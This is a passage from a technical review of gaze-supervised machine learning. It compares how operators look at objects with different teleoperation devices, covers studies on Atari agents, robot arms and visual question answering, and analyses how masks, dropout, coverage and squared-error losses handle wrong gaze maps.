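|---|---|---|
| Natural | Own hands, wearing eye-tracking glasses | Both |
| Hand-held gripper | A robot's gripper without its arm | First |
| Leader | A robot arm that the person moved directly | First |
| Leader-follower | The same arm, while a second arm at a distance copied it | First |
| Headset, own view | Own hands, seen through a camera at head position | Second |
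| Headset, top view | Own hands, seen from the robot's overhead camera | Second |

Each group had eight people, half of whom used the devices in reverse order. Everyone practised until they could do the task without dropping anything.

For each attempt, the researchers measured the average distance in the image from the gaze point to the relevant object, meaning the fork or spoon during picking and its destination during placing. They also measured the distance to the gripper or hand:

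b = 1 if distance(gaze, object) < distance(gaze, gripper), otherwise b = 0

The goal-to-control gaze ratio is the average of b over a person's attempts. Despite its name, it is a proportion, so 0.75 means that gaze was closer to the object in three out of four attempts. The measure is crude because an attempt in which gaze was barely closer to the object counts the same as one in which gaze never left it.

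The leader-follower device drew people's gaze towards the gripper. During picking, people looked at the relevant object significantly less with this device than with the other three in the first group. During placing, they looked at it significantly less than with natural handling or the leader arm. In the second group, people looked at the relevant object less with the overhead view than with the headset with the person's own view. In both groups, they looked at it more while picking than while placing.

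Ishida and colleagues argue that operators have to watch a distant arm's gripper because they can't feel where it is or what it is touching. People in the kitchen studies handled things directly, so those studies are a weaker guide to where robot operators look than the similarity of the tasks suggests.

Telling people to look at the item while picking and the destination while placing partly counteracted the shift, raising the ratio in both groups. Everyone did the task without this instruction first, so practice may account for some of the change. The instruction also increased reported workload in the headset group. Gaze that follows an instruction reflects what the experimenter already believes is important, and developers who know which object matters could mark it themselves in the images.

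### Policies trained on each device's gaze

Ishida and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a trained robot. All their policies learned to put a pink fork in a green cup from the same leader-follower demonstrations, so only the gaze data differed. For each of the first group's four devices, they trained a separate model to predict gaze and ran it on the demonstration images. They kept each image clear around the predicted gaze point and mixed fractal patterns into the rest, to teach the policy not to rely on the surroundings. They also trained a baseline policy without gaze data.

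The table gives success rates over 16 trials, in the familiar scene and with distracting objects added. The ranges are 95% Wilson confidence intervals calculated from the number of successes.

| Source of gaze | Picking, familiar scene | Placing, familiar scene | Picking, with distractors | Placing, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% (7–43) | 37.5% (18–61) |
| Natural | 75.0% | 100% | 68.8% (44–86) | 81.3% (57–93) |
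| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% (51–90) | 18.8% (7–43) |
| Leader | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% (14–56) | 50.0% (28–72) |
| Leader-follower | 0% | 18.8% | 0% (0–19) | 18.8% (7–43) |

Natural gaze helped most when irrelevant objects were present, which is when gaze supervision is supposed to help. In that condition, successful picks rose from 3 to 11 out of 16. The intervals for the two success rates barely miss overlapping, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

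The harm from leader-follower gaze is clearer in the familiar scene, without distractors. Adding gaze there cut picking from 7 successes to none and placing from 15 to 3, which is unlikely to be chance, even though the gaze came from the same kind of device as the demonstrations. With distractors, picking fell from 3 successes to none, which could easily be chance.

The simplest explanation is that gaze on the gripper marks the wrong thing for the robot. The robot's joint sensors already give the gripper's position, so the operator's glances at it add little, while the fractal patterns obscure the fork. The results for the hand-held gripper fit this explanation less well. Its gaze data worked well for picking but reduced successful placements in the familiar scene from 15 to 5, and the researchers reported no significant difference between its gaze ratio and that of natural handling.

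The gaze predictors may explain part of the pattern, since a poor predictor could hide the fork even if the operator had looked at it. The policies received only gaze predicted for images from a different camera, not recorded gaze, and Ishida and colleagues acknowledge that gaze divided between several things may be harder to predict. The predictors also sampled the video at different intervals, from every second frame for natural picking to every twelfth for leader-follower picking, because attempts took longer with some devices.

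The confidence intervals cover only chance variation between trials, not what might change if the researchers retrained the policies, recorded other people or chose a different task. The policy experiment had just one task. To test directly whether the predictor is at fault, researchers could record operators' gaze during the demonstrations themselves, then train one policy on the recorded gaze and another on predictions of it. If both policies failed, the cause would more likely be where the operators looked, or how the method used their gaze, than the predictor.

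## Whether a machine needs what a person looks at

Operators steering a distant robot arm keep looking at its gripper, which the robot can already locate from its joint sensors. Their gaze may accurately reflect what they needed to see and still be a poor guide for the robot. The transfer premise is that a machine must use whatever a person must look at. It can fail even when the demonstrator is skilled and the eye tracker is accurate, because people and machines get information in different ways.

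### How a policy's information differs from a person's

A policy usually receives the whole image at one resolution, so it has less need to search than a person does. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) make this point about models that caption photographs in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. A person looks around a new picture to find what is worth describing, whereas the models process all 196 patches of the image at once. Someone looking for a man in a red hat may check a dozen other people first, and the gaze map marks all of them, even though most of those looks would have been unnecessary with sharp peripheral vision.

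A machine may also need to look at things that a person can remember. In the Atari game Seaquest, a bar at the bottom of the screen shows how much oxygen the player's submarine has left. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that players rarely look at indicators like this because they can remember them and check back occasionally. A policy that receives one frame at a time can't remember the oxygen level, so a human gaze map gives the bar too little weight for that policy.

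Leaving out the oxygen bar in Seaquest may do less harm than it seems. Guo and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score, and varied how much the agents valued later points. Agents that gave later points less weight concentrated on nearby enemies, as people do. They scored 15% higher in Seaquest than agents with the usual setting, which also attended to the oxygen bar. Leaving out the bar probably does harm only when oxygen is running low.

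Poor memory also makes people look at things more often than a machine would need to. Someone reading a chart may check the legend several times because looking again is easier than remembering what it says. Each look gives the legend more weight in the gaze data, but a model with the whole chart in its input gains nothing from the repetition.

Robots may also lack a sense that people rely on, such as touch. Pani and colleagues' policy receives joint positions and the gripper's state as numbers, but no touch signals. It may have to watch an object in its grip to detect slipping, which a person could feel. People whose gaze is recorded while they use their own hands would tend not to look at that object.

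Finally, a robot can use several cameras at once. In Pani and colleagues' study, operators saw one of three views at a time, while the policy received all three. The researchers used depth measurements and the cameras' positions to calculate where a gaze point in one view should fall in the others, then refined the result by matching image details. In a check on five tasks, this worked for 71.0% of targets in the right wrist camera and 79.4% in the left. When it failed, they used a map centred on the middle of the image. Even a perfect transfer covers only what the operator was looking at. If the wrist camera shows a cup catching on something while the operator is looking elsewhere in the top view, the map leaves out the problem.

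### Do trained agents attend where people look?

One way to test the transfer premise is to train a machine without gaze data and then see which parts of the image it relies on. Saran, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, did this with reinforcement-learning agents for six Atari games. They took 100 frames from each agent's play and used a model trained on real players' gaze to predict where a person would look. To measure the agent's attention, they blurred small areas of the frame and recorded how much this changed the network's output. They compared the two maps using KL divergence:

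KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) is the human map's weight at place i and Q(i) is the agent's. The result is 0 if the maps are identical, and it rises when the agent gives little weight to places where people look. Places with no human weight add nothing to the sum. Saran and colleagues chose the measure for this property because people may attend covertly to places they don't look at.

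| Human gaze map | Same game's agent | Closest agent from another game |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 1.72 | 3.13 (Ms Pacman) |
| Breakout | 2.09 | 3.80 (Ms Pacman) |
| Centipede | 1.86 | 3.34 (Ms Pacman) |
| Ms Pacman | 1.78 | 4.53 (Asterix) |
| Phoenix | 3.55 | 3.59 (Ms Pacman) |
| Seaquest | 3.03 | 3.51 (Ms Pacman) |

For every game, that game's own agent was the best match, though only narrowly for Phoenix. The Ms Pacman agent came second for all five other games, perhaps because its attention was widely spread. A spread-out map never scores very badly on this measure because it has some weight everywhere.

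Agents trained on other games are also easy to beat. Each game has its own layout, so an agent could beat them by attending to where things usually happen on the screen, regardless of what is happening in a given frame. A stricter test would compare the agent's map for one frame with the human map for a different frame of the same game.

Guo and colleagues measured how closely the agents' attention matched predicted human gaze during training. The correlation was already 0.170 before training, because even an untrained network responds to conspicuous features, and it rose to 0.320 afterwards. Similarity to human attention also rose with the game score (an average correlation of 0.813), but many things change together as an agent learns. The comparison across several other learning algorithms is more informative. Those whose attention was more human-like tended to score higher, with an average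 correlation of 0.631 over five games.

The agents also made mistakes when their attention was human-like. In Montezuma's Revenge, their attention was less human-like than usual just before they lost a life, and in one case the agent had overlooked an enemy. But in Ms Pacman and Seaquest, their attention was more human-like than usual just before they lost a life. In one frame, the agent attended to Pac-Man and a ghost much as a person would, then ran into the ghost.

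Christian and colleagues' results show that a similarity score can be misleading. They compared the attention of four captioning models with the gaze of 49 people, who viewed 200 photographs and described either the scene or what someone in it was paying attention to. The models reached 47–89% of the agreement between one person and another. The two that agreed best with people spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 image patches, while human gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The score was a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the weights, so an almost flat map can score well if its tiny differences are in the right order.

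Some agreement with human gaze also appears in large general-purpose models that were not trained on it. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested two models on 4,887 scenes, asking them either to search for an object or to view the scene freely. The models' predictions matched human fixations better when the person had been given the same goal as the model, even when the object was absent.

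These comparisons give the transfer premise some support. If a machine that has never received gaze data comes to rely on the same objects as people, it probably needs those objects. But the agents learned this from the game score alone, so the comparisons don't show that gaze supervision would have improved them. It might have made them learn faster or been redundant. Gaze supervision can help more in behavioural cloning, where the policy has no score to learn from and only a limited number of demonstrations.

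Agreement between a model's attention and human gaze is even weaker evidence when the model was trained to match gaze. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that the ten patches a robot policy attended to most contained 51% of the human gaze weight after gaze training, compared with 19% without it. This shows that the training moved the policy's attention closer to human gaze, as intended, but not that the robot needed those patches.

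### The negative result from visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. Models of the late 2010s often guessed from the question alone. A test called VQA-CP exposes this by changing how common each answer is between training and test. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in the training data and "yes" is more common in the test data.

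Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, were designed to make models use the image by training them on the regions people considered important. Both measure the model's sensitivity to a region, which is how much an answer's score would change if the region's features changed slightly. HINT ranks the regions by human attention and penalises the model if its sensitivities for the correct answer give a different ranking. SCR divides the regions into influential and non-influential. It penalises the model if a non-influential region affects the correct answer more than an influential one does, or if the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more. Each method improved accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 percentage points.

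Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with irrelevant and random cues, which should have been useless, in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (also circulated as *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*). For the irrelevant cues, they subtracted each region's human score from 1, so the most important region became the least important. For the random cues, they gave each region a random score, which they either kept throughout training or replaced on every pass through the data.

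| Cues used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The original model, without either method, scored 40.1%. Models trained on irrelevant cues came within 0.3 points of those trained on human-based ones, and none of the differences between types of cue was statistically significant. Models trained on different cues also tended to get the same questions right.

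Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the extra loss weakened the model's habit of answering "no", regardless of which regions it directed the model to. With HINT and human-based cues, accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. Test accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes/no questions, but hardly changed (47.2% to 47.5%) on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. On an ordinary test, where each answer was about as common as in training, HINT made the model worse.

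To check the explanation, the researchers dropped the cues and added a penalty that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This crude method reached 48.9%.

The content of the cues had a small effect that is not visible in the overall scores. On questions in the "other" answer category, SCR scored 48.0% with human-based cues and 45.1% with random ones, but random cues did better on yes/no questions, which made up the difference. Human-based cues also made the models rely somewhat more on relevant regions. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only about 30% of HINT's correct answers.

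None of these studies tested eye tracking. HINT's human attention maps came from people using a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred image they needed, and SCR's cues came from written explanations. The results still matter for the methods of gaze studies, because they show that a large gain from human attention data can have almost nothing to do with where people attended.

### Later attempts to make human cues count

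In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) found a method in which the content of the cues did matter. They trained a model to match human importance scores, answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when given only unimportant regions, and be insensitive to unimportant regions. On artificial scenes with changed answer frequencies, accuracy was 36.8% without cues, 43.8% with correct cues and 33.3% with random ones. The pattern was similar but weaker on mouse-based human attention data, where the figures were 28.8%, 31.2% and 27.5%. HINT and SCR mostly failed to beat models trained without cues.

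Ying and colleagues also found that a human-like explanation predicted a correct answer only if it was faithful, meaning it reflected what the model relied on. This is another reason to distrust comparisons based on attention maps alone.

Cues can also fail because the machine's input lacks what they point to. Many of these models receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that this list contained everything needed for only 30% of the training questions in one large dataset. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, directing the model to the right place teaches it to rely on the wrong object. When the researchers corrected the training inputs and cues, and tested on questions where the necessary information was present, the gain from the VisFIS method on tests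 with changed answer frequencies grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points. The same corrections did not consistently help on the mouse-based data, where it was harder to tell which objects a question required.

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, tested transfer with real eye tracking and a current model. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched pictures. A large model then wrote reasoning for each question, linking each step to a point in the image, and the researchers trained a smaller model on that reasoning. They varied how the large model had to use the person's fixations. They then trained most versions of the smaller model further by reinforcement learning, without gaze data.

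| Use of human fixations | Accuracy | Agreement with human gaze | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% |
| Every fixation, but from another trial | 55.8% | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% |
| A selection of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% |
| A selection, plus other places if needed | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% |

Agreement here measures how much better than chance the model's points predict where people looked, in bits per fixation. The version that agreed most with human gaze was about 8 points less accurate than the one trained without gaze, and no better than the one trained on fixations from the wrong trial. It often revisited the same places and became confused. Sarch and colleagues point out that human fixations reflect limits of perception and memory that the model doesn't share.

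Treating the fixations as suggestions worked better, improving accuracy by 1.1 points over using no gaze. Most of this gain came from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. The overall advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning, although the gaze-trained model's reasoning still pointed at or near the right object more often (84.1% versus 79.8%). The researchers shuffled the fixations only in the version that used all of them, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1 points came from where people had looked.

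### The control that gaze studies need

A study that compares gaze supervision only with no gaze supervision can't separate the content of the gaze maps from the other effects of the training method. That takes a third system, trained with the same loss but with maps that don't show where the person was looking at that moment. If A is each system's score, the total gain splits into two parts:

A(real gaze) − A(no gaze) = [A(real gaze) − A(control)] + [A(control) − A(no gaze)]

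The gain over a system trained without gaze has two parts. The first is the effect of having the right maps, and the second is the effect of the method with the wrong ones. With changing random cues as the control, HINT's gain of 8.1 points splits into 0.1 from the right maps and 8.0 from the method. VisFIS's gain of 7.0 points on artificial scenes splits into 10.5 and −3.5, because training with random cues gave worse results than training without gaze. A bad enough control would make any gaze data look valuable, so real gaze should beat both the control and the system trained without gaze.

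Different controls rule out different explanations. A uniform map gives every patch the same weight, so it tests whether the extra loss helps even when it favours no part of the image. But it can't show whether a gain comes from concentrating attention. An inverted map favours the places the person didn't look at. But if the person looked at a tenth of the image, the inverted map marks the other nine tenths, so it differs from the original in area as well as location.

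Shuffled maps are usually the most informative control. Each frame gets a real gaze map from another moment, which removes only the link between the gaze and the frame. The maps keep their typical size and concentration, and any bias towards the centre of the screen. The replacement should come from the same game or task, since otherwise the real maps could perform better just by marking the right general area. It should also come from a distant moment or another demonstration, because a person's gaze may hardly move between neighbouring frames. Developers should tune the weight of the gaze loss separately for the real and shuffled maps, so that the real maps don't perform better just because the weight was chosen to suit them.

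Few gaze studies include a control with shuffled gaze. Saran and colleagues replaced gaze with maps of movement on the screen, and Pani and colleagues tried uniform, central and computer-predicted maps, but neither group reports testing shuffled gaze.

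## How gaze enters training and what happens when it is wrong

A control with shuffled gaze can show whether the content of the gaze maps matters, but not how a wrong map causes harm, which depends on how the method uses the map. The training premise is that the method passes on where the person looked without adding harm, and different methods violate it in different ways.

Suppose a picture from inside a car has four cells containing, in order, a traffic light, a pedestrian, the brake lamp on the dashboard and empty sky. If the driver looks only at the traffic light and notices the pedestrian out of the corner of their eye, the gaze map is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the pedestrian is a false negative. If the driver divides their gaze equally between the traffic light and the brake lamp, the map is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The pedestrian is still a false negative, and the lamp is a false positive.

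### Building a map from past and future gaze

Real gaze maps usually combine several video frames. Before rescaling, GABRIL's map for frame i is

ḡᵢ = Σ α^|j| · N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|)), summed over j from −k to k

N is a Gaussian centred on the gaze point recorded j frames away, and γ is its width in the current frame. Both α and β are below 1, so α gives distant frames less weight and β makes their Gaussians wider.

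Banayeeanzade and colleagues widen the Gaussians because an object may have moved since the player looked at it. But they set β to 0.99, so a Gaussian three frames away is only about 3% wider than the current one. Most of the allowance for movement comes from the large basic width.

The same number of frames also covers different lengths of time in different games, because players chose a speed of 10 to 20 frames per second. The tea-makers looked away from an object about 0.6 seconds before their hands had finished with it. With α at 0.7, a look 0.6 seconds ago has a weight of at most 12% at 10 frames per second, and about 1% at 20.

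Future gaze can correct a false negative if the driver first notices the pedestrian with peripheral vision and looks at them a moment later. It can also add errors to earlier frames. If the driver glances at the brake lamp when it lights up, the map also marks the dashboard in the frames just before braking.

In driving, as in Atari games, GABRIL's wide Gaussians tolerate errors in the recorded gaze but also give weight to things the driver wasn't looking at. Each Gaussian has a width of 30 pixels in a 320 by 180 picture. If the picture filled the monitor, an error of 0.77 degrees, the average in the Gazepoint test, would move the gaze point about 5 pixels, and the place the driver actually looked at would keep 98% of the maximum weight. But a billboard 30 pixels from the recorded point would get 61%, and the area with at least half the maximum weight covers about 7% of the picture.

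### Masking the picture

The most direct way to use a gaze map is to multiply the picture by it. A hard mask with the map (1, 0, 0, 0) keeps the traffic light and turns the other three cells black. The policy then can't respond to the pedestrian, however good its training data are. The map that includes the lamp also hides the pedestrian, and it leaves the lamp visible, so the policy can still learn the shortcut.

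AGIL, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced for Atari games in 2018, has a safeguard against this. As Saran and colleagues describe it, the network has two pathways. One receives the original picture and the other receives the picture multiplied by a predicted gaze map, and the network averages their outputs to choose an action. A pedestrian missing from the masked picture would still appear in the original. *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (2019) takes a similar precaution in driving by stacking the masked picture with the original as a single input.

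Both methods need gaze when the system is deployed, but no person is there to supply it. A second network has to predict it from the image, and its mistakes directly affect the policy's actions. The predictor can also be causally confused. In the demonstrations, drivers look at the reason for stopping, such as a pedestrian, while the brake lamp is lit, so the predictor could learn to use the lamp as a cue for marking the pedestrian. When the policy drives, the lamp stays off until the policy brakes, so the predictor may fail to mark the pedestrian in time.

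It is possible to mask facts instead of pixels. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* first turns an Atari frame into statements such as "the player is close to an enemy", each with a probability. It then multiplies each probability by a gaze score s. For a statement about one object, s is the share of the predicted gaze map that falls inside the object's box. For a statement about several objects,

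s = 1 − Π(1 − sⱼ)

so two objects with half the gaze each give a score of 0.75. The paper describes this as raising the probability of facts about objects that people look at, but multiplying by a number no greater than 1 can only lower it. In the driving example, "a pedestrian is in the road" might start with a probability of 0.95 and end with 0, so a rule that says to brake for pedestrians would have no effect. The policy learns its rules from these reduced probabilities, so it presumably needs the gaze predictor at deployment too.

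### Dropping features away from the gaze point

Dropout is a standard training technique that sets randomly chosen features in a network to zero, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, made the probability depend on gaze. Where the gaze map has the value G, between 0 and 1, the chance of keeping a feature is

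K = 1 − dp(1 − G)

The maximum chance of dropping a feature, dp, is 0.7. Features at the gaze point are always kept, while those in unmarked places are kept 30% of the time.

They applied this after each of the network's first two layers. If the two random choices are independent, a feature at the pedestrian's position gets through both only about 9% of the time. The policy can still learn to brake for pedestrians, but it gets far fewer chances to. If the map marks a brake lamp, the lamp's features get through every time, which makes the lamp a more dependable cue than the pedestrian.

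This method also needs predicted gaze at deployment. Dropping features at random while driving would make the steering jitter, so Chen and colleagues multiply each feature by K instead. In their tests, this increased the average steering error by only 0.08 degrees compared with averaging many random passes. Multiplying by K also means that a false negative keeps weakening the pedestrian's features after training.

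### Sharp vision only near the gaze point

*Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose vision, like a person's, is sharpest at the gaze point. Its operators wore a virtual reality headset that tracked their eyes while they controlled two robot arms and a movable camera. The policy divides the camera image into small patches near the gaze point and larger patches further out, then shrinks them all to the same size, so the outer ones lose detail. This takes 20 patches instead of 324 and cuts the computation in the image-processing part by 94%, whether or not people look at the right things.

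The robot has no human gaze to use when it acts alone, so the researchers tried two ways of predicting it. In one, a separate network predicts the gaze point from a small copy of the image before the policy acts. In the other, the policy predicts its next gaze points along with its movements, starting from the centre of the image. The second method needs less computation, but it has to predict where to look in the next image from the current one.

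A false negative here blurs the pedestrian instead of removing them. Whether that matters depends on how much detail the policy needs. In one of the robot tasks, the policy had to shift its gaze from a package to a small hook at the edge of its view. The version that predicted gaze and movement together struggled because the hook had already lost much of its detail. A gaze mistake can therefore persist, because it blurs the detail the policy needs to correct it.

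With this method, a false positive does more damage than a simple marking error, because sharp vision has only one centre and moving it to a distraction also blurs whatever the policy needed. Chuang and colleagues found that unfamiliar objects in the scene could draw the separate network's predicted gaze away from the task.

### Predicting gaze as a second output

Instead of filtering the picture, a policy can learn to predict where the person looked. Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021), in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, trained a simulated drone to find a truck in a forest. Their network has shared layers followed by two separate outputs, one for four joystick values and one for the two coordinates of the gaze point. They trained it to reduce

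L = λ₁‖predicted gaze − gaze‖² + λ₂‖predicted action − action‖²

with both weights set to 1. The idea is that features useful for both predictions are more likely to be relevant to the task. At deployment, developers can ignore the gaze output, so the drone needs neither an eye tracker nor a gaze map.

In this method, a false negative does little direct harm. The network has to encode where the traffic light is, but the formula doesn't penalize it for also encoding the pedestrian, and the action term encourages it to do so. The shared layers have limited capacity, though, so information about gaze could displace other information.

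A false positive is more worrying because it can teach the network a shortcut. To predict when the driver will glance at the brake lamp, the shared layers have to detect that the lamp has come on. The part of the network that chooses actions can then use that signal.

Predicting a single point also works poorly when there are several reasonable places to look. Suppose the operator looks at a tree on the left half the time and a tree on the right half the time, with nothing in the image to indicate which. The squared error is smallest if the network predicts the point midway between them, where the operator never looked. Bera and colleagues saw gaze switching rapidly between obstacles, although they report that their network learned to reproduce the pattern.

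### The coverage loss

Saran and colleagues wanted to avoid two drawbacks of masks, which need gaze at deployment and remove things that a person may have used without looking at them. Their coverage loss compares the gaze map with the activations in the last image-processing layer, and only during training. It first combines the activations at each position into one number, f, and turns these numbers into shares that sum to 1 using a softmax:

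qᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fₖ)

The loss is the KL divergence from the gaze map g to these shares, the same measure they used to compare trained agents with people:

KL(g‖q) = Σ gᵢ log(gᵢ / qᵢ)

Cells without gaze add nothing to the sum, so there is "no penalty for activations where the demonstrator did not pay attention", as Saran and colleagues write.

The softmax makes the attention shares sum to 1, so any attention the model gives the pedestrian comes out of the traffic light's share. Suppose the model divides its attention equally between the two, which is sensible. The light's share is then 0.5, and the loss is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69. The loss would be zero if the model gave all its attention to the light.

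The slope of the loss with respect to each cell's activation is the model's share minus the map's share. For the pedestrian, this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so training lowers the activation there. For the light, it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training raises the activation by the same amount.

Even so, the coverage loss is much gentler than a mask. It depends only on the difference between activations, so the network can reduce it by responding more strongly to the light without responding less to the pedestrian. If the light's activation is 5 and the pedestrian's is 2, the loss is only about 0.05. The action term may also keep the pedestrian's activation high, because predicting braking depends on it.

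The loss is also much larger when the model misses the place the person looked at. Saran and colleagues add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the loss to about 36 if the model ignores the traffic light completely. The loss is only 0.69 if the model shares its attention, so their claim is roughly right about which error is penalized more.

That severity becomes a weakness when the gaze map contains a false positive. The loss was designed to stop a model overlooking things, so it penalizes the model just as heavily for overlooking something it should ignore. Suppose the driver looked equally at the light and the brake lamp, but the lamp was irrelevant. A model that gives 95% of its attention to the light and 5% to the lamp has a loss of 0.83. Ignoring the lamp altogether raises the loss to about 17, while dividing attention equally reduces it to zero.

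The full training objective weights the coverage loss by α and the imitation loss by 1 − α. For behavioural cloning, Saran and colleagues tried seven values of α between 0.01 and 0.9. Choosing the value that works best gives some protection against poor gaze data, since developers should settle on a small α if the gaze map is harmful, but it can't protect against a map that is good in most frames and wrong in a few critical ones.

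The coverage loss doesn't always work as intended either. In one Ms Pacman example, the human gaze map had two peaks, but the trained network attended to only one. The researchers measured this with their blurring test, whereas the loss applies to activations, so the network may have responded to both places in the supervised layer and then used only one.

### GABRIL's squared-error loss

GABRIL also supervises activations and needs no gaze at deployment. It applies a softmax to the activation sizes averaged across the stack and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The loss is

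L_gaze = (1/M) Σ (qᵢ − gᵢ)²

averaged over the training frames, where M is the number of positions in the map. Banayeeanzade and colleagues intend it to lower activations in places where the person didn't look, so here the penalty on unmarked places is deliberate.

The table compares the two losses when the gaze map is wholly on the traffic light.

| Model's attention | Coverage loss | Squared-error loss |
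|---|---|---|
| All on the light | 0 | 0 |
| 90% light, 10% pedestrian | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 50% light, 50% pedestrian | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| 25% on each cell | 1.39 | 0.188 |
| All on the pedestrian | about 36 | 0.5 |

The columns use different scales, and developers choose a separate weight for each loss, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Under squared error, the penalty for dividing attention between the light and the pedestrian is a quarter of the penalty for ignoring the light. Under the coverage loss, it is about a fiftieth. Squared error therefore penalizes a model relatively more for attending to something the person didn't look at. A hard mask has no graded penalty, because it removes the pedestrian regardless of what the model would have done with them.

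Of the two losses, squared error penalises a model less for ignoring a false positive. GABRIL scales its maps so that the highest value is 1, so equal looks at the light and the lamp give (1, 0, 1, 0). A model that divides its attention equally between them has a loss of 0.125, and one that ignores the lamp has a loss of 0.25. Training still favours attending to the lamp, but the penalty for ignoring it is limited.

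The loss of 0.125 also shows a mismatch in the method. The model's attention shares sum to 1, while the values in GABRIL's map can sum to much more, so no attention pattern can match a map with two full peaks or one wide Gaussian. The closest match leaves out some of the weaker marks and reduces others. If one place has a value of 1 and another has 0.34 because the player looked at it three frames ago, the loss is smallest when the second place gets 17% of the attention. The coverage loss first scales the map to sum to 1, so the second place would get 25%.

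### Penalising only what lies outside the map

Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, use a loss that is nearly the reverse of the coverage loss. Several of them also worked on GABRIL, but here they replaced human gaze with maps of important objects chosen by a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. They give the difficulty of modelling peripheral vision as one reason. Their extra term is

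λ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖

where ψ stands for the network's activations and ⊙ means multiplying position by position. Wherever g is 1 the penalty disappears, and wherever g is 0 it applies in full.

A false positive does less harm here than with the coverage loss. The map allows the network to respond to the brake lamp but doesn't reward it for doing so, so the network is as likely to rely on the lamp as in ordinary behavioural cloning. A false negative does more harm than with the coverage loss, because responding more strongly to the traffic light no longer offsets a response to the pedestrian. The network can partly avoid the penalty by shrinking the pedestrian's activations and using larger weights in later layers. Cutting an activation to a tenth cuts its square to a hundredth, while the later layers can restore its influence on the action.

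A developer with human gaze data could use the same loss, which would suit recordings with many stray glances but few omissions. The coverage loss would be safer for a demonstrator who relies heavily on peripheral vision.

### Attention weights in a transformer

For vision-language-action models, Pani and colleagues apply the KL divergence to the attention weights themselves:

S = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), with an extra loss of λ KL(G‖S)

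Q is a list of numbers summarising the instruction, K contains a similar list for each image patch, and d is the length of each list. G is the gaze map, divided into the same patches. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* uses the same loss with synthetic gaze. Neither method needs gaze at deployment.

In the four-cell example, attending equally to the light and the pedestrian again gives a loss of ln 2. The attention weights sum to 1, so the patches compete even without gaze supervision, but the gaze loss pushes weight toward the patches the person looked at. The strength of that push depends on λ. Splitting attention equally adds only about 0.0007 to the total loss when λ is 0.001, the value that worked best in both robot studies, but 6.9 when λ is 10.

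A false negative may also be less serious in a transformer than the formula suggests. In the main model in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models*, the part that produces movements has its own attention to the image patches, and the gaze loss doesn't directly supervise that attention. This part can still use the pedestrian's patch when the supervised weights are low.

Sometimes the method introduces false positives. When gaze transfer between cameras fails, Pani and colleagues substitute a map of the image centre, which teaches the policy to attend there whether or not anything useful is present. Leaving out the gaze loss for that camera would avoid the problem, and GABRIL can already train on a mixture of frames with and without gaze.

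### What GABRIL's proposition is worth

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support their loss with a proposition about when a policy is robust, meaning that changes in irrelevant factors don't affect its actions. They write the policy as π(o) = f(ψ(o)), where ψ turns the image o into features and f turns the features into an action. Another function, φ, recovers the gaze map g from the features, so g = φ(ψ(o)).

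The proposition needs two conditions. One is the invariance condition, that irrelevant factors don't influence gaze. The other is that φ can be inverted, so that the gaze map determines the features exactly. The proof is then short:

π(o) = f(ψ(o)) = f(φ⁻¹(g))

The action now depends only on the gaze map, so switching the brake lamp on or off can change the action only if it changes the map.

The proof is correct, but the second condition describes a policy that nobody would want. If a driver looks at a traffic light the same way whether it is red or green, the gaze map is the same in both cases. A policy that depends only on gaze would not be misled by the brake lamp, but it would have to act the same way at both lights and so could not obey the signal.

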